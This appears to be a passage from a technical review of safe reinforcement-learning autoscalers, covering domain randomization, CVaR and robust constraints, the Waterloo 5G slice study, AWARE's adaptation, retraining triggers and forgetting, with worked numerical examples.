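Domain randomization widens $p(s)$ by drawing new conditions at the start of each training episode. For an autoscaler, these could include the request rate, the size and speed of surges, the start-up time of replicas and the delay in its readings. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that the method works only if the randomized range covers the real conditions. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that bounds on this range that are too narrow give too little variety, while bounds that are too wide can reduce performance.

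Demirel, Wang and colleagues at Ericsson (2025) tested the method on a controller that chooses how densely to encode each radio transmission. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, they trained two identical neural networks on equal amounts of simulated data. One was trained only on users with a constant supply of data to send, and the other on 1,500 combinations of cell size, bandwidth, traffic, user speed and other settings. The two performed equally well on constant traffic, but the broadly trained network had reported throughput gains of about 4× on bursty traffic and 2× on mixed traffic.

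It also did well somewhat outside its training range. The fastest users in its training moved at 108 km/h, yet in a test at 100–200 km/h it matched the specialized policy, which had trained under those conditions. But the experiment measured throughput, so it provides no evidence about missed targets.

Demirel and colleagues list three difficulties with training on a wider range of conditions. First, the number of combinations grows rapidly, with five quantities of ten values each giving 100,000. Second, unrestricted sampling produces physically impossible situations that distort what the policy learns, so experts have to set bounds. Third, rewards that vary widely between episodes make training unstable. To counter this, they suggest starting with easy conditions and adding variety gradually. Their training used about 3 billion samples.

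### Limiting the worst cases

Randomized training still optimizes an average, so a controller can score well even if it fails completely in a rare condition. Risk-constrained training limits the bad cases directly, usually by constraining conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The earlier comparison of two controllers by their worst 0.1% of intervals used the same measure.

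Suppose a controller misses its target in 2% of intervals in 18 of 20 training runs, 30% in another and 50% in the last. The average is 5.8%, which satisfies a limit of 10%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average of the worst two runs, or 40%, which exceeds the limit, so the policy has to improve.

During training, the controller has to estimate this tail. One common method assumes that the cost $C$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

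$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ the point below which a share $\alpha$ of it lies. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor after $\sigma$ is 1.75. In the example, $\sigma$ is 11.8 percentage points, so the formula gives 26.6% instead of the true 40%. Rare, severe failures are exactly where a normal curve fits worst. *Asynchronous Risk-Aware Multi-Agent Packet Routing for Ultra-Dense LEO Satellite Networks* (2025) avoids this assumption by training a network to predict any percentile of the cost. Its developers argue that an average limit overlooks sudden latency spikes that can spread congestion.

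CVaR covers only the worst outcomes that training produced, however. Robust constrained training instead requires the policy to meet its limit under every model in a chosen set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_c^P(\pi) \le d .$$

For an autoscaler, $\mathcal{U}$ could contain every start-up time from 20 to 90 seconds. The mathematics is harder because the model that causes the most violations may not be the one that gives the lowest reward. Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, reduces the worst-case cost whenever it exceeds the limit and otherwise raises the worst-case reward. The method provably finds a policy that meets the limit and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many rounds. *Rectified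 Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also avoids relying on the property behind the multiplier method, which is that solving the problem with a penalty on cost also solves the problem with a limit on cost. Neither guarantee extends to a system outside $\mathcal{U}$, such as one whose replicas take two minutes to start.

### The Waterloo slice-scaling study

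Sulaiman, Ahmadi and colleagues at the University of Waterloo combined randomized traffic with a CVaR limit in *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their controller sets the bandwidth of one slice every minute. Users of the slice download images, and at most 10% of the traffic may receive fewer than two images per second.

The researchers measured download speeds on a small emulated network at 1 to 5 users per second and 10% to 80% of the bandwidth. They trained and tested every controller on a statistical model of those measurements. PPO and CPO (a method with a limit on average cost) trained on a traffic pattern from Milan scaled to 1–3 users per second. The Waterloo controller trained on random traffic, as did a version of CPO with a steep extra penalty for exceeding 10%. A simple rule with no training reserved enough bandwidth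 for the predicted peak under poor network conditions. In the second test, they added 2 users per second to the Milan pattern, raising it to 3–5.

| Controller | Bandwidth, 1–3 users/s | Poor service | Bandwidth, 3–5 users/s | Poor service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.2% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 40.8% |
| CPO | 37.2% | 8.42% | 39.4% | 44.5% |
| CPO, random traffic and extra penalty | 52.5% | 1.06% | 53.9% | 8.98% |
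| Waterloo controller | 39% | 6.73% | 56% | 7.19% |
| Simple rule | 50.8% | 1.01% | 77.7% | 0.995% |

CPO met its 10% limit on familiar traffic but exceeded it more than fourfold on the heavier traffic. All the learned controllers received a forecast of the next minute's traffic, so CPO and PPO had the higher load in their inputs. They still added only about two percentage points of bandwidth, because they had never needed more.

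The Waterloo controller stayed within the limit using 28% less bandwidth than the simple rule. But traffic of 3–5 users per second was unseen only for PPO and CPO. The network model covered 1–5 users per second, and the random training traffic presumably did too. The study therefore shows the benefit of broad training but not how a controller behaves beyond its training range. It also doesn't separate the effect of random traffic from that of the CVaR limit, because no controller combined random traffic with a plain average limit.

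In a further test, the researchers covered more extreme conditions by holding the network in a single condition throughout each run, from very good to very bad. Their controller met the limit until conditions were about 1.5 standard deviations worse than average. At three standard deviations worse, 30.4% of traffic received poor service. Training with $\alpha = 0.1$ limits the average of the worst tenth of cases, so a much rarer condition can still break the limit.

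### Adapting after deployment with AWARE

A fixed policy may eventually encounter conditions that its training did not cover, however broad that training was. In the *SlicePlanner* simulations, which included a surge to 2.5 times the normal traffic, the reinforcement-learning controller had fixed parameters and violated latency limits at rates of 10.5% and 13.4% on two slices. Retraining can adapt such a policy, but it takes time. When Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023) moved FIRM's learned autoscaler from one application to another in *AWARE*, its reward fell by 45.6% on average, and it needed about 230 training episodes to recover. When the load on the same application changed from low to high, the reward fell by 21.8% and recovery took about 107 episodes.

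AWARE shortens this process with a learned description of each application. A neural network condenses 20 high-reward records of the controller managing the application into a list of 64 numbers. Applications with similar load patterns and sensitivity to processor and memory limits get similar lists. A shared policy receives the list as an extra input, so it can start from what worked for similar applications.

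AWARE also uses the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards to determine when to retrain. It resumes training when the mean falls below one threshold or the standard deviation rises above another, and stops once both are acceptable again.

Finally, the ordinary Kubernetes autoscalers can run the application while a new policy learns from their logs. Once the policy's reward matches theirs, it takes over and continues learning on the live system. Without this initial stage, learners in Qiu and colleagues' tests had 56 times as many violations as the rule-based autoscalers in the first 100 episodes of training, and still 10 times as many in episodes 301–400.

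The paper's three headline results each have a different comparison:

| Result | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 5.5 times faster adaptation | FIRM's method of starting from the weights of a policy trained for another application |
| Reward loss below 3.6% | A policy that had finished training |
| 16.9 times fewer violations during training | The same learner without the autoscalers' help |

None of these comparisons is with the rule-based autoscalers alone. Over its first 400 episodes, a learner without help averaged about 25 times as many violations as those autoscalers. Dividing 25 by AWARE's 16.9-fold reduction suggests that AWARE still had about one and a half times as many violations as the autoscalers while it learned, though the two figures come from different experiments.

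The adaptation may also be too slow for many workloads. An episode has 100 steps. If a step lasts 15 seconds, as in RLScale-Bench, 230 episodes take four days, and a 5.5-fold improvement reduces that to about 17 hours. Adaptation at that speed is useful after a software release but too slow to help during a ten-minute surge.

Qiu and colleagues generated 1,000 applications by combining 16 typical components, trained AWARE on 800 of them and tested it on the other 200. The test applications were therefore new combinations of familiar components. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AWARE would need further training for applications unlike those it was trained on.

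### Choosing a retraining trigger

A trigger based on reward can overlook violations. AWARE's reward adds a term for meeting the latency target to a term for using resources fully. With equal weights and two resources, it is

$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{target}}{\text{latency}}\right) + \frac{u_1 + u_2}{2},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the shares of each resource in use. Suppose that load rises, latency settles 25% above its target and use of both resources climbs from 60% to 80%. The first term falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.2. The reward stays at 1.6 while the service misses its target in every interval, so the trigger never fires. An operator should therefore watch the violation rate separately.

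*Agar* (2026) applies retraining to an autoscaler that uses learned models of each service rather than a learned policy. When a service's resource use leaves the range its model allows, the system refits that model in the background, then waits at least 60 seconds before refitting again so that a brief disturbance doesn't trigger repeated retraining. When the system misses a latency target, it refits the models of all services. In the paper's tests, full retraining was necessary at most once per run.

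Another option is to watch the workload itself. Sahu, Sahu and colleagues (2026) extended AWARE's approach to measure how far the workload distribution has moved. After a shift, the controller clears its stored experience and starts exploring again. They report that this avoids the sharp performance drops of standard methods on unfamiliar workloads. But a controller tries bad allocations when it explores, so without a fallback, exploring again adds risk just when the service is already under strain.

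Real workloads also rarely change at one clear moment. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023) ran a change detector on a smoothly varying signal, and slightly increasing its sensitivity made it report 34 changes. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), which concerns machine-learning models in general, treats retraining as a repeated choice between updating and waiting, based on signs of drift, recent performance and the cost of an update. In its experiments, a cautious learned rule did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so timing mattered as well as number.

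### What broader training and retraining cost

Controllers trained for a wider range of conditions may need to reserve extra capacity. In the Waterloo study, CPO trained with random traffic and an extra penalty used 52.5% of the bandwidth on familiar traffic, compared with 37.2% for ordinary CPO. The Waterloo controller used 39%, so the amount of extra bandwidth depends heavily on how the training discourages bad cases.

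Retraining can make a policy forget earlier conditions. When the Waterloo researchers fine-tuned their controller on one favourable network condition, it used less bandwidth there. But when it returned to the heavier traffic, poor service rose from 7.19% to 9.06%, which used up two-thirds of the margin below 10%. In REGUARD's tests on Sage, fine-tuning on failures alone did much more damage.

Hamadanian and colleagues reduce forgetting by anchoring the policy. They keep a small sample of past situations. While training on the present workload, they limit how far the policy's choices may change in stored situations that differ clearly from it:

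$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\bigr) \le c \quad\text{on those situations}.$$

The researchers tested anchoring on a computer systems task, reducing the delay caused by slow servers, with two workloads recorded in production. On one, anchoring had a latency measure of 1,048–1,076, compared with 1,701 for the best other method that learned during operation and 984 for a policy trained on everything in advance. On the other, it scored 586–617, close to A2C's 604. The method needs a workload the controller can observe. The scores exclude an initial exploration period, so they don't reflect violations during early learning.

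In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained simulated robots through repeated changes, such as losing and regaining a leg, while keeping the same speed limit. Violations rose after each change with every method, even though the researchers told the learning programs when the changes occurred. They conclude that safe methods tend to forget and that methods designed to remember tend to violate limits. Their results for the running robot support the claim about forgetting mainly for CPO, which forgot more than twice as much as plain PPO. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier forgot only slightly more than plain PPO and had about a ninth of its violations.

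Adding a violation penalty to a method that protects important network weights gave the fewest violations on both running robots. But on a robot arm that had to avoid tipping a coffee mug, the same combination completed only 14% of tasks, while CPO completed 85%. A resource controller could similarly avoid violations by giving background jobs too few resources, so an operator should check both latency and resource use after retraining.

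### Retraining the policy or guarding it

Retraining makes most sense after a lasting change, such as new hardware or permanently higher demand. Without retraining, a guard would have to intervene indefinitely, and using the fallback most of the time removes most of the savings. Retraining may also stop the policy from making mistakes that a guard can only limit.

It is usually better not to retrain the policy for brief or rare conditions. A surge will be over before retraining finishes, and the updated policy may do worse in ordinary traffic. Retraining also makes earlier test results less useful, because they describe a different policy, and alarm thresholds based on the old policy's value estimates need to be reset. The choice of algorithm may need to be reconsidered too, since Zhang and colleagues found in RLScale-Bench that no algorithm kept the same rank on every traffic pattern.

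A rough calculation can help with cases in between. Suppose a change causes 40 extra missed intervals a day, and retraining would eliminate them but cause 300 misses in the process. Retraining will then have prevented as many misses as it caused after seven and a half days. If a guard cuts the extra misses to five a day, reaching that point takes 60 days, though retraining may be worthwhile sooner if the operator also counts the extra resources the guard uses.

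The operator can often keep a fallback in control while a copy of the policy trains on a mixture of old and new traffic. AWARE offers a similar option for important applications. The fallback's logs contain few examples of the copy's choices, so the copy still needs tests on held-out traffic from before and after the change. If the copy does better than the original policy on the new traffic but worse on the old, the operator can keep both policies and use the original when earlier conditions return.
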